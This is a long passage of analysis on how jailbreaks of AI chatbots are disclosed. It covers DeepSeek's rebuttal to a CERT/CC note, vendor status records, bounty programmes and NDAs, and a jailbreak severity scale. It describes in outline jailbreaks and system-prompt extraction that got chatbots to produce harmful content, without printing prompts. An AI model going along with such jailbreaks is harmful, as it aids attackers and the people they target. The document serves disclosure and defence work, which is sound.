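DeepSeek, a Chinese company, replied on 27 March 2025, 21 days after CERT/CC's notice and 29 days before publication. In the statement CERT/CC printed, DeepSeek gave thanks for the report and said it had discussed it internally. It had concluded that the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the report's example were "hallucinations of the large model", so no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the case "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than "an architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

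A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a company gives its model before a conversation begins. Companies often keep it hidden, partly because knowing what the company has told the model to refuse can help an attacker. A model asked for its system prompt may make up a convincing one, which is what DeepSeek meant by a hallucination. "Internal parameters" is vaguer and probably refers to settings the chatbot claimed to have.

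CERT/CC's description of the jailbreaks doesn't mention a leaked system prompt or leaked parameters. DeepSeek was evidently responding in its public rebuttal to an example in the private report, perhaps a conversation in which its chatbot seemed to list its own settings. DeepSeek replied weeks before CERT/CC would normally have circulated a draft, so it had probably not seen the sentence about a "systemic weakness" in many AI systems.

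DeepSeek may well be right about the hallucination. Only DeepSeek can compare the chatbot's output with the real instructions, but an outsider could make a rough check by asking for the system prompt in several new conversations. Text that was identical each time would more likely be genuine than text that kept changing. CERT/CC did not report such a check or dispute DeepSeek's account.

However, DeepSeek's conclusion doesn't follow from this. A chatbot can explain how to make a weapon without revealing anything about its own set-up, so the jailbreak may have worked even if no system prompt leaked, and it may have worked because of something basic in how the model operates.

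DeepSeek conceded that the jailbreak worked. It defined a traditional jailbreak as "bypassing security restrictions through specific contexts", which is close to CERT/CC's description of Inception. The two organisations therefore agreed that a user could get around the chatbot's safeguards, but disagreed about what to call this.

DeepSeek had some reason to call the attack "traditional", because Inception resembles the older DeepInception. However, a working attack is arguably more embarrassing for a vendor when it is old.

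"Architectural-level" is harder to assess because DeepSeek didn't define it. If DeepSeek meant the design of its own service, its engineers could reasonably rule out a flaw there, since the jailbreak apparently gave nobody access to its servers or other users' data. If it meant how language models work in general, one example from its own chatbot couldn't show whether there was a flaw, and DeepSeek didn't address other companies' models.

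DeepSeek's reply also leaves out much of what CERT/CC asks vendors to provide. The company addressed whether the flaw was real, in its own terms, and gave its reasons. It didn't say whether it had already changed anything or when it might, and its promise to "continue to improve" included no date or result that users could check.

### Which definition would make "Not Affected" right

In the CSAF file, CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as not affected by a flaw whose title names DeepSeek as an example. That status is correct if the flaw is a leak of DeepSeek's hidden instructions and the model did invent the text. This definition is the closest to DeepSeek's own reasoning, but CERT/CC defined the flaw differently.

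Listing DeepSeek as not affected would also be correct if "vulnerability" covered only defects in software or system design, not model behaviour. NVIDIA has argued for a similar limit on what gets a CVE ID. But by that definition none of the eight services, including ChatGPT and Gemini, would be affected, and CERT/CC would have had no reason to publish the note.

Under CERT/CC's current guidance, DeepSeek's status should be Affected, which also covers flaws that a vendor has decided not to fix. CERT/CC's example is a kind of attack that the vendor doesn't try to defend against. A company that sees jailbreaks as a nuisance rather than a security flaw is in much the same position. It can explain its view in a statement, but its status should still be Affected. DeepSeek may never have seen this guidance.

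CERT/CC could have corrected DeepSeek's status even under its older rules. It gave a vendor's own acknowledgement as an example of evidence strong enough to mark that vendor as Affected, and DeepSeek's remark about bypassing security restrictions comes close to an acknowledgement. CERT/CC could also have written an addendum, as it usually does when it disagrees with a vendor. Instead, it listed DeepSeek as vulnerable in one part of the note and as Not Affected in another, without pointing out the conflict.

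DeepSeek's entry is labeled Not Affected overall, although its status for Liddle's jailbreak is Unknown. CERT/CC also sorts vendors by status and then alphabetically, so DeepSeek comes first in the list, above Anthropic. Perhaps CERT/CC thought DeepSeek's statement made the disagreement clear enough. It may do so for people who read the whole page, but others are likely to be misled.

DeepSeek's reply mentioned only one "example", which may be why its status for Liddle's jailbreak is Unknown. DeepSeek may have overlooked that jailbreak, or CERT/CC may have added it to the case after DeepSeek replied. If CERT/CC added it later, the Inception report probably came first, and the order of the reports would not explain why CERT/CC notified Meta twelve days after most of the other vendors.

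### Six companies without a statement

The entries for the other six companies differ only in their notification dates. Under each name, CERT/CC printed "We have not received a statement from the vendor." This is probably stock text that VINCE inserts when the statement field is empty. In January, CERT/CC printed the same sentence under OpenAI's name, even though it quoted an OpenAI spokesperson earlier on the page.

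The sentence therefore doesn't show that a company failed to reply. Vendors can also send the coordinators a private message or an email, write in the case discussion or, according to CERT/CC, ask for a conference call. CERT/CC doesn't routinely publish these exchanges. A notification date also doesn't show whether the right person at the company read the notice.

The six companies' records, and their later conduct where anyone has reported it, offer a few clues.

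**OpenAI** provided a few sentences about Time Bandit in January. In April, CERT/CC quoted nothing from OpenAI, though the company had 50 days' notice and had dealt with a case from the same finder weeks earlier.

**Google** may have stayed silent in April 2025 because it objected to the whole procedure. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the AI testing non-profit FAR.AI, describe Google's position in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). They report that Google does not consider disclosure programmes the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". A company with that view would have little to enter in a form for a yes or no and perhaps a repair date. But Google also has the status Unknown in CERT/CC's note on Okta's HTTP/2 flaw, so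 its silence may have had nothing to do with AI.

**Meta** could probably have claimed to be Not Affected by Liddle's jailbreak, since CERT/CC didn't list Meta AI as vulnerable to it. CERT/CC would normally accept such a claim, but Meta's status is Unknown for that jailbreak too. This is slight evidence that nobody at Meta was following the case closely, although Meta may also have been unable to confirm that its chatbot resisted the prompt.

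**X** had only 17 days' notice, which might excuse its silence. A later case involving the same chatbot, Grok, suggests more time might not have helped. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to Grok's developer, xAI, at its address for reporting problems with its models, and included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the only reply was automated. This is one case, told by people campaigning for a better system, and xAI may have acted on the report without telling Barton-Cooper.

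For **Anthropic** and **Mistral AI**, the note gives only the date of the notice.

None of the six companies appears to have commented publicly on the April note. The Hacker News quoted several security firms on other AI flaws in the same article but had no comment from a chatbot vendor on the two jailbreaks. Neither it nor Cyber Security News mentioned asking the vendors for comment. OpenAI gave its January statement to a news site that was working on its own story, so the lack of comment in April may be partly because reporters didn't ask.

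### Possible reasons for saying nothing

Some young AI companies may have had nobody registered to file a statement when the notice arrived. Filing one requires a VINCE account and membership in the company's vendor group. CERT/CC adds people to the group automatically if it already has a verified email address or similar proof of who they are, and has two people validate anyone else. Not being registered is a poor excuse for Google, and DeepSeek submitted a statement within three weeks.

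Competition may also have deterred vendors. In the April 2024 version of its advice, CERT/CC told vendors that everyone in a case could see their status and statement before publication, a rule it has since dropped. If the rule still applied in March 2025, an AI company that admitted a weakness would have revealed it to its direct competitors. But the statement was going to become public within weeks, so secrecy can't have mattered much.

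Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect a more calculated motive. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting the risks of their models because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If a company acknowledges a report and someone later uses the jailbreak to cause harm, the acknowledgement shows that the company knew of the danger. As evidence that liability worries the industry, Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI later withdrew some of its support.

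The liability explanation doesn't fully fit the April note. CERT/CC published the date on which it notified each company, so a plaintiff could show that a company had been warned even if it never replied. Silence only spared the company from admitting that the flaw was real. OpenAI's testimony is also weak evidence about vulnerability reports, because a company can want protection from lawsuits without telling its security staff to ignore CERT/CC. Many vendors also leave their entries blank for ordinary web server flaws, so AI liability isn't needed to explain a blank entry.

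Fear of liability may still have had a small effect, and so may the exclusion of jailbreaks from most bounty programmes. But the six entries would be exactly the same if answering such notices was simply nobody's job.

### "Altered services to prevent the jailbreak"

CERT/CC wrote under "Solution" that "various affected vendors" had "provided statements on the issue" and "altered services to prevent the jailbreak". The vendor entries support neither claim. The only statement is from DeepSeek, which is listed as Not Affected. DeepSeek promised future improvements but did not report any change it had already made.

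Most likely, some of the six companies replied privately. "Statements" would then mean emails or messages to the coordinators, while "We have not received a statement" would mean only that a company had not filled in the form in VINCE, as may have happened with OpenAI in January. Why CERT/CC quoted nobody in April is less clear, but the companies may have asked it not to.

Alternatively, CERT/CC or the finders may have retried the jailbreaks, seen them fail and inferred that the companies had changed something. That would explain the mention of altered services but not of statements, and CERT/CC reported no such test.

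The timing of CERT/CC's edits could explain part of the mismatch. If vendors replied during the four days before the last revision, CERT/CC may have updated the "Solution" section but not the vendor entries.

CERT/CC's note covered two jailbreaks but referred to "the jailbreak". This may be careless drafting, or it may mean that the companies had dealt with only one of them. Cyber Security News did not clear this up. It reported that affected vendors had "begun to issue statements and implement mitigations", but its only example was DeepSeek.

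Even if private replies explain everything, the sentence is of little practical use. "Various" could mean two companies or six. A hospital with a staff assistant built on Anthropic's Claude, for example, couldn't have told from the note whether Anthropic had made changes or whether the changes covered both jailbreaks. It also couldn't have told whether they applied to the model it was renting through Anthropic's programming interface or only to the public chatbot.

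CERT/CC could have cleared up at least the first point with a short addendum for each company, as it has done for ordinary software. Its 2020 note on flaws in Treck's network software had no statement from SonicWall, which sells firewalls. CERT/CC wrote in an addendum that SonicWall had mentioned it did not use Treck's software in its operating system, and linked to a page on SonicWall's community site. A similar sentence about Anthropic would have given the hospital more information than the whole "Solution" section did.

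### What users can conclude from the silence

In July 2026, fifteen months after the note came out, DeepSeek's was still the only statement in CERT/CC's CSAF file, although the other companies could have added theirs after publication. Without a statement from a company, its users have no admission that the flaw existed, no description of a change and no date after which they could expect the jailbreak to fail. They also have no public commitment to cite if the jailbreak returns.

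A vendor can change a hosted chatbot without telling anyone, so the companies with missing statements may still have made fixes. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are critical of the companies, write that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it.

Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release, which gives it unusually good access. In its experience, the companies listen to reports but dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. A company that treated CERT/CC's notice this way could have the status Unknown even if it fixed both jailbreaks within a week, as could a company that never opened the email and fixed nothing.

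A company could have published useful details without helping attackers. It could have written, for instance, that it changed the filters on its public chatbot on 2 April, that the change did not yet cover business customers, and that the reported prompts had failed in 98 of 100 attempts since then. These details contain no jailbreak, but outsiders could have used them to check the company's work, and business customers would have known that they were still at risk.

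### One vendor, not affected

The machine-readable version of the April note is more misleading than the text. The vendor data in CERT/CC's CSAF file lists only DeepSeek, with one catch-all product called "DeepSeek Products". The file marks this product as known not affected by Inception and gives it no status for Liddle's jailbreak. Anyone whose software relied on these fields would conclude that CERT/CC had looked at one company and cleared it.

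This happens because CERT/CC's CSAF files have no value for Unknown. The file therefore omits the entries for the six companies with that status for both jailbreaks, along with DeepSeek's Unknown for Liddle's jailbreak. Microsoft never had an entry. No company chose Affected, and CERT/CC didn't assign that status to anyone, so only DeepSeek's denial is left. The file names all eight services, but only in the written description, which a program that matches products is unlikely to use.

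The effect of the April file depends on the program that imports it. Companies use DefectDojo to track security problems in their systems. According to DefectDojo's *CSAF*, it creates a separate finding for each combination of flaw and product, and imports products marked "known not affected" as inactive. It would presumably create one inactive finding from this file, for Inception in DeepSeek's products. A company that used ChatGPT or Gemini would find nothing under either name, while one that used DeepSeek would see its chatbot apparently marked as unaffected, although CERT/CC had described it as vulnerable.

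The problem is older than CERT/CC's work on chatbots. In August 2022, CERT/CC published a note on a flaw in muhttpd, a small web server inside some home modems, that let outsiders read any file on the device. CERT/CC's technical guide uses the CSAF file from that note as an example. The file lists two telecoms companies, AT&T as known not affected and SaskTel with no status. It lists no company as affected.

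Information missing from CERT/CC's file on the April jailbreaks is much harder to find elsewhere because they have no CVE ID. The flaw in muhttpd has one, so a company could use it to find the vulnerable versions in other databases.

CERT/CC offers the missing statuses in another machine-readable form. Its guide gives a separate web address for each note that returns every vendor's status for every flaw. A programmer who knew about it could presumably retrieve the six Unknown entries for the April note. But CSAF is meant to let companies read advisories from many publishers in the same way, and most companies have little reason to write extra code for a single publisher.

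The January file's empty vendor list is less misleading than the April file, because a careful user might guess that something is missing. DeepSeek's reply made the April file look more complete but also made it wrong. A more candid company would also have looked worse than the others. If OpenAI had written that ChatGPT was vulnerable and that it had since fixed the problem, it would correctly have been the only company in the file listed as Affected.

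## What AI providers' own reporting programmes accept

The six companies that gave CERT/CC no statement in April 2025 may have thought a jailbreak report belonged elsewhere. Early that year, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for outsiders to report security flaws. They directed people who found jailbreaks to an email address, a feedback button or a web form.

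By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were paying for one kind of jailbreak, those that get dangerous biological information out of a model, but only from people who had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic had also opened an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and people who found them could warn other companies. Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) still excluded jailbreaks from their programmes.

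| Company | Route in spring 2025 | Route in 2026 | Confidentiality in 2026 | May finders tell other vendors? | Promise of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Web form for model behaviour | Private biology bounty; other harms case by case | NDA for the biology bounty | Unclear under the NDA | None known for jailbreaks |
| Anthropic | Email; bounty by invitation | Email, public biology form, private biology bounty, open cyber programme | NDA for the biology bounty; agreed timing for cyber | Yes for cyber; biology bounty requires consent | Three business days, perhaps not for jailbreaks |
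| Google | Feedback inside the product | Feedback inside the product | None known | No known restriction | None |
| xAI | Not known | Email | None known | Not addressed | None |
| Meta | Not known | Excluded from its disclosure programme | Not known | Not known | None known |
| Microsoft | Copilot bounty, normally unpaid | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| DeepSeek | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |
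| Mistral AI | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known | Not known |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Their claim would mean that DeepSeek and Mistral AI had no such route, though they discussed neither company by name. DeepSeek answered CERT/CC within three weeks, so a coordinator could reach it, but an individual who found a jailbreak might have had more trouble.

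### Forms, buttons and email addresses in spring 2025

In July 2024, OpenAI's Bugcrowd page listed issues that people could not report through Bugcrowd, starting with jailbreaks. Above the list, OpenAI warned readers in capital letters to stop and not skim. It asked finders to use a separate form for feedback on model behaviour. If these rules still applied that winter, following OpenAI's referral to Bugcrowd would have led Kuszmar to a link to that form.

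Under the same rules, OpenAI promised a prompt first response to bounty submissions but not to reports sent through the form. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that people who find jailbreaks may lack protection from legal action when a company leaves jailbreaks out of its security rules, because asking a chatbot for forbidden answers breaks the company's terms of use. OpenAI's safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules, did however cover research on model behaviour.

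Anthropic was more welcoming to jailbreak reports. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated on 14 February 2025, excluded jailbreaks from its list of security flaws, but the company invited people to email them in with enough detail to repeat the result. It also asked anyone who found a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company separately. This is good advice for jailbreaks that work across chatbots, though it means a lot of work for the finder.

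Anthropic promised to acknowledge reports within three business days, though this may not have covered jailbreaks, which its policy excluded. If the promise applied to CERT/CC's notice of 6 March, a reply was due by 11 March, but a private reply would not have appeared in the published note.

The policy was also unclear about reporting to coordinators such as CERT/CC. Anthropic asked finders not to tell any third party about a flaw until Anthropic gave written notice, but it promised never to restrict reports of similar flaws in other companies' services. On a strict reading, a finder could tell Google that a prompt worked on Gemini but needed Anthropic's permission to tell CERT/CC that it worked on Claude. Anthropic probably did not intend this, and the rule may not have applied to jailbreaks.

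In March 2025, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* put jailbreaks in a user's own session out of scope and mentioned a dedicated channel for problems with content. Microsoft's Copilot bounty rules were similar in December 2024, when attacks that produced content "shown only to the attacker" typically earned no reward. Most jailbreaks fit that description because the person who types the prompt is also the one who reads the answer.

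In March 2025, while CERT/CC's first notices were going out, Longpre and Appel complained in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that AI bounties often covered only security flaws and that many companies offered just an email address, which doesn't let finders stay anonymous or follow a report's progress. They also wrote that some researchers tell one developer and ignore the others. The rules above help explain why, since someone who wanted to warn just these four companies about Inception would have had to fill in OpenAI's form, email Anthropic, click a button in Gemini and send Microsoft a report it would probably not pay for.

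### When a leaked system prompt counts

DeepSeek told CERT/CC that its chatbot had invented the system prompt in the report's example rather than leaking a real one. Its competitors' rules on leaked system prompts varied. Microsoft listed cases where a model "supposedly" leaks its system prompt among the submissions that typically earn no reward. Google would consider a leaked prompt only if it contained sensitive information. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it doesn't try to stop people extracting Claude's system prompts, which it publishes anyway.

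DeepSeek's argument would therefore have been a good reason for Microsoft to refuse a reward, and Anthropic would not have needed it.

### The providers' case against jailbreak bounties

Google has given more detailed reasons than the other companies for excluding jailbreaks. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reviews the first year of rewards for flaws in Google's generative AI products. Google had received more than 140 reports and paid out over $50,000. About one in six reports led to a product change, a rate similar to that of its other reward programmes. Google therefore had no general difficulty with AI flaws, but it left out jailbreaks because they usually affect only the user's own session, it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and a model may have an infinite number of them.

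The argument about the user's own session works for most security flaws, where the victim is another customer, but less well for jailbreaks. If someone gets a chatbot to write a convincing phishing email, the victims are the people who receive it, who may never have used the chatbot.

Duplicates are a problem for a company that pays only the first person to report a jailbreak, because two people may submit prompts that use the same idea in almost entirely different words. This is a reason not to pay for reports, rather than to refuse them. CERT/CC pays nobody, so it could accept both of the April jailbreaks without deciding how closely they were related.

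The point about infinite jailbreaks is probably right, and it applies to Anthropic too. In 2026, Anthropic admitted that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", The Decoder reported, while setting up a team to monitor its channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The two companies started from much the same premise but reached opposite conclusions about whether to invite reports.

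Brown and Jaycox also said that reports are hard to check. A failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak may mean that the report is wrong, that Google's staff are doing something differently, or that the jailbreak works about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, if each try were independent, a tester would need 69 attempts for an even chance of seeing it work at least once and about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. For the same reason, ten refusals in ten tries after a fix are only weak evidence that the fix worked.

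OpenAI made the argument more briefly in its 2024 rules, writing that safety problems in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

Google said in December 2024 that it would keep the scope of its AI rewards under review and planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks. Ten months later it opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws, paying up to $20,000, but again excluded jailbreaks. Two of its security managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, conceded that the scope of its earlier AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

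The new rules made Google's position clearer. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) asked people to report unsafe content through the feedback tools inside each product, because these record details that Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour, such as the model version. The reason is sound, since CERT/CC's April note gave no model versions, and Google's engineers may have had to guess which Gemini model the finders had used. A report made inside the product would have included the version.

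Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools and found them unsuitable for a serious report. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and cannot track the report. Google also has a form for content that is illegal in the user's country, but warns that submitting it does not guarantee action. Both tools let a finder report the answer a jailbreak produced but not explain the method behind it, so Google's staff might receive a hundred complaints about different answers without learning that one technique had caused them all.

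In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google wrote that it doesn't consider a "Vulnerability Reward Program" the right format for problems with content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe this as an objection to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, which is broader than what Google wrote. A company can decline to pay for jailbreaks and still give finders a reporting address, a case number and a reply. Google could address most of its critics' complaints without a reward programme by adding a field for the jailbreak method to its feedback tools and acknowledging reports.

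Brown and Jaycox wrote that "we buy bugs, not silence", and that Google asks for reasonable notice before publication but doesn't try to control what people disclose. Google wouldn't pay for a transferable jailbreak, but this policy wouldn't stop the finder from reporting it to CERT/CC or OpenAI.

### Biology bounties and their NDAs

In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was then starting an invitation-only round that paid up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet released. It ran a second round in 2025 on its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs.

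By 2026 this had become a standing programme for biology. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the classifiers. Accepted applicants receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the latest protected model. Anthropic grades the answers using a private guide and pays more for answers that are more detailed and accurate.

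In July 2025, twelve weeks after CERT/CC's April note, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical threats. A later round in April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 for the first prompt to clear all five of its questions from a fresh chat without triggering the company's moderation. OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward on 9 July and turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme.

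These rules avoid most of the objections that Google and OpenAI raised. Because the questions are fixed, the company can check whether a prompt works. OpenAI pays for the first complete success, so it has less need to compare similar prompts. In biology, the harm to people outside the conversation is obvious. Neither company has to pay for every jailbreak, even though a model may have an infinite number of them.

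Kuszmar or Liddle would have earned nothing from these bounties for the April 2025 jailbreaks unless the same prompt also worked on a set of biology questions they had not seen.

OpenAI (2026) opened a broader Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March, but it mainly covers cases where someone hijacks another person's AI agent or gets around account controls. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. That exception could cover a serious jailbreak, but a finder can't know in advance whether it will.

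OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology bounties both require an NDA. OpenAI's 2026 terms state that "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Anthropic lets participants say that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, including one it has already fixed.

Some secrecy makes sense because a prompt that gets biological weapons advice out of Claude may also work on other models, and fixing Claude doesn't fix them. For the same reason, the other companies ought to hear about it. Suppose a participant in both programmes finds a prompt that works on Claude and ChatGPT and sends it to OpenAI first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it legally ambiguous whether the participant may then tell Anthropic. It is also unclear whether the participant may tell CERT/CC. Anthropic says in its general policy that it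 will never restrict reports to other services, but its bounty terms forbid disclosure without consent. The full agreements may contain exceptions, but participants can't rely on an exception the public terms don't mention.

Someone who reports a jailbreak to CERT/CC first keeps control of the information but might lose the reward. Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, and it might not count one as novel if CERT/CC had already reported it.

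Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover the full prompts and the harmful answers but to let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected companies. These terms would allow a notice like the one CERT/CC published in April 2025, which gave no prompts.

The claim that people outside the bounties have no safe way to send developers a jailbreak involving biological, chemical or nuclear weapons is too strong. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page had a form for anyone to submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats, and it didn't mention an application. In May, Anthropic was also inviting reports of any jailbreak by email. A form and an inbox may be poor substitutes for a case handler, and the form didn't cover chemical or nuclear weapons. The claim is more accurate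 for OpenAI.

Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme on the HackerOne platform in May and moved security reports to a public bounty there. Anthropic used to ask finders to send separate reports to every affected AI company, but the new rules only permit this. This small change removes a useful reminder for people who have never reported a transferable flaw.

### Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks

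Shortly after Claude Fable 5 launched in 2026, the US government had the model withdrawn over an alleged jailbreak that helped with cyberattacks. When Anthropic restored access worldwide, it also opened a HackerOne programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, which is its most open route for reporting jailbreaks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the relaunch on 3 July.

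Anyone can submit to this Anthropic programme without an NDA, but it does not pay for reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and the rules explicitly allow them to report the same jailbreak to other vendors.

Like CERT/CC's procedure, these terms let the finder keep the right to publish and give the vendor time to respond. But the finder has to contact the other vendors, and there is no known date after which the finder can publish without Anthropic's agreement, whereas CERT/CC publishes after 45 days by default. The programme also covers only one model and one type of harm, so a jailbreak that got drug recipes out of Fable 5 would have to go to the email address instead.

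Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about biology because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. The timing supports them, since Anthropic opened the programme while it was trying to show that it could handle such reports. But the subjects also differ. Security researchers have published flaws for decades, and defenders can use them to repair software, whereas there is no comparable repair for a published method of making a pathogen. That might justify keeping biological answers secret permanently, but it's a weaker reason to stop a finder from saying, once Anthropic has fixed a jailbreak, that it existed.

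### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Companies have no common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Alongside the new programme, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in its Project Glasswing security initiative. Google's own reward programme excludes jailbreak reports.

The scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

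- **Capability gain:** how far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker find the technique?

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. The assessor can raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

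Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would have a severity level of zero, because an attacker can already find the flaw with any security scanner. CERT/CC's Affected label, by contrast, stays the same after a repair.

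The severity of a jailbreak on this scale depends heavily on the model. If the Inception prompt still worked in 2026, it might get a phishing email and some clumsy malware out of a weak model. That would give a competent attacker nothing new, so it would probably score zero. The same prompt could be very dangerous on a model that can find flaws no other tool can find. CERT/CC would have trouble publishing one CJS level for a jailbreak that affects eight services, because each service might need its own.

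None of the four questions covers whether the jailbreak works on other companies' models. CERT/CC said the April jailbreaks posed more risk than their low individual severity suggested because they worked across companies' models. An assessor could consider transfer when deciding whether to raise a level, but Anthropic's examples of reasons to do so don't include it. Transfer might even lower the score, because Claude adds little if an attacker can already get the same help from a competitor's chatbot with the same prompt. Such a score may fairly measure the extra danger from one model, but it is a bad guide to whether somebody should warn the whole industry.

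A jailbreak that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score zero on discoverability, while one that is already public gets full marks. This is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but if Anthropic uses the level to decide how quickly to act, a careful finder will get a slower response than someone who posts the prompt on social media.

The CJS scale still improves on private grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade reports by unpublished rules and have an interest in grading them low, since each serious jailbreak is bad publicity. They welcome the scale and ask for similar ones in other areas of risk, ideally with an independent expert to hear appeals. Under the draft, Anthropic still decides the level, but outsiders can argue with the company about the individual scores.

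### xAI's inbox and Meta's exclusion

xAI's written rules in early 2026 looked much like Anthropic's general ones. xAI asked people to report security flaws through its bounty programme on HackerOne and to email jailbreaks to its AI safety team. On its *Trust & Safety* page in June 2026, xAI told people with safety concerns that "we take every report seriously".

Barton-Cooper had sent the report of the Grok jailbreak to the jailbreak address the previous October, with screenshots of several harmful answers, and received only an automated reply. That was the right address, because xAI's bounty rules direct reports of problems with its models there. The reply shows that the address worked, but not that a person read the report.

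A finder needs an answer from a person to decide what to do next. Without one, Barton-Cooper could not tell whether publishing even a general description would put people at risk. Anthropic makes a modest promise to acknowledge reports within three business days, but xAI made no equivalent promise for jailbreaks. xAI's automated reply had already created a record that it received the report, so it could not have avoided one by withholding a human answer.

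Less is known about Meta. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Meta, like Google and xAI, explicitly excludes jailbreaks and other problems with a model's content from its disclosure programme. They also cite the Summer 2026 Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment, SpaceXAI a D-, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ each. These grades are a poor measure of how a company handles jailbreak reports, since Google got the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, which pay for some of them.

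### How quickly a company can fix a jailbreak

Google argues that jailbreaks need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". If so, a 45-day deadline makes little sense for them, and neither does a form with a field for the expected repair date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are campaigning for new reporting rules, reply that some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Their article gives no results for any particular method.

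The two sides may be talking about different repairs. Kotsovinos and Flynn refer to "long-term, model-wide safety training", which changes how the model responds. A classifier is separate from the model, and a company can change it much sooner. Anthropic made the classifiers for Fable 5 stricter than those for earlier models, and accepted that they would block more harmless requests. A company could therefore put a classifier in place within the 45 days and retrain the model later, provided it told CERT/CC that the classifier was a temporary fix.

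Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that partly supports Google. It combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. With so many, blocking jailbreaks one report at a time would achieve little. But if the other two models held up better, as the result implies, the number of jailbreaks depends a good deal on the company's defences, and a company can learn from reports where those defences are weak.

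Barton-Cooper and Gleave's theory that fear of lawsuits keeps companies silent doesn't fit OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties well, because both companies pay people to create records of jailbreaks. An NDA keeps the reports from the public, but it would not normally stop a court from ordering a company to produce them. The theory may still explain some of the difference between the two companies' reporting rules. Anthropic, which has the more open rules, lobbied against the liability bill that OpenAI testified in favour of. With only two companies to compare, this could easily be a coincidence.

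## Jailbreaks disclosed to several vendors without CERT/CC

A finder can warn several companies about a jailbreak without CERT/CC. Some finders write to each company themselves, while others publish immediately or announce the discovery but withhold the details. In four well-known cases between 2023 and 2026, finders handled disclosure themselves. No public record shows when any of them told a company, and only Microsoft described a fix, which covered only its own products. CERT/CC's April 2025 note gives a notification date for seven companies, which makes it the best record of the five disclosures, although its information on fixes is hardly better.

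### Two early cases, in 2023 and 2024

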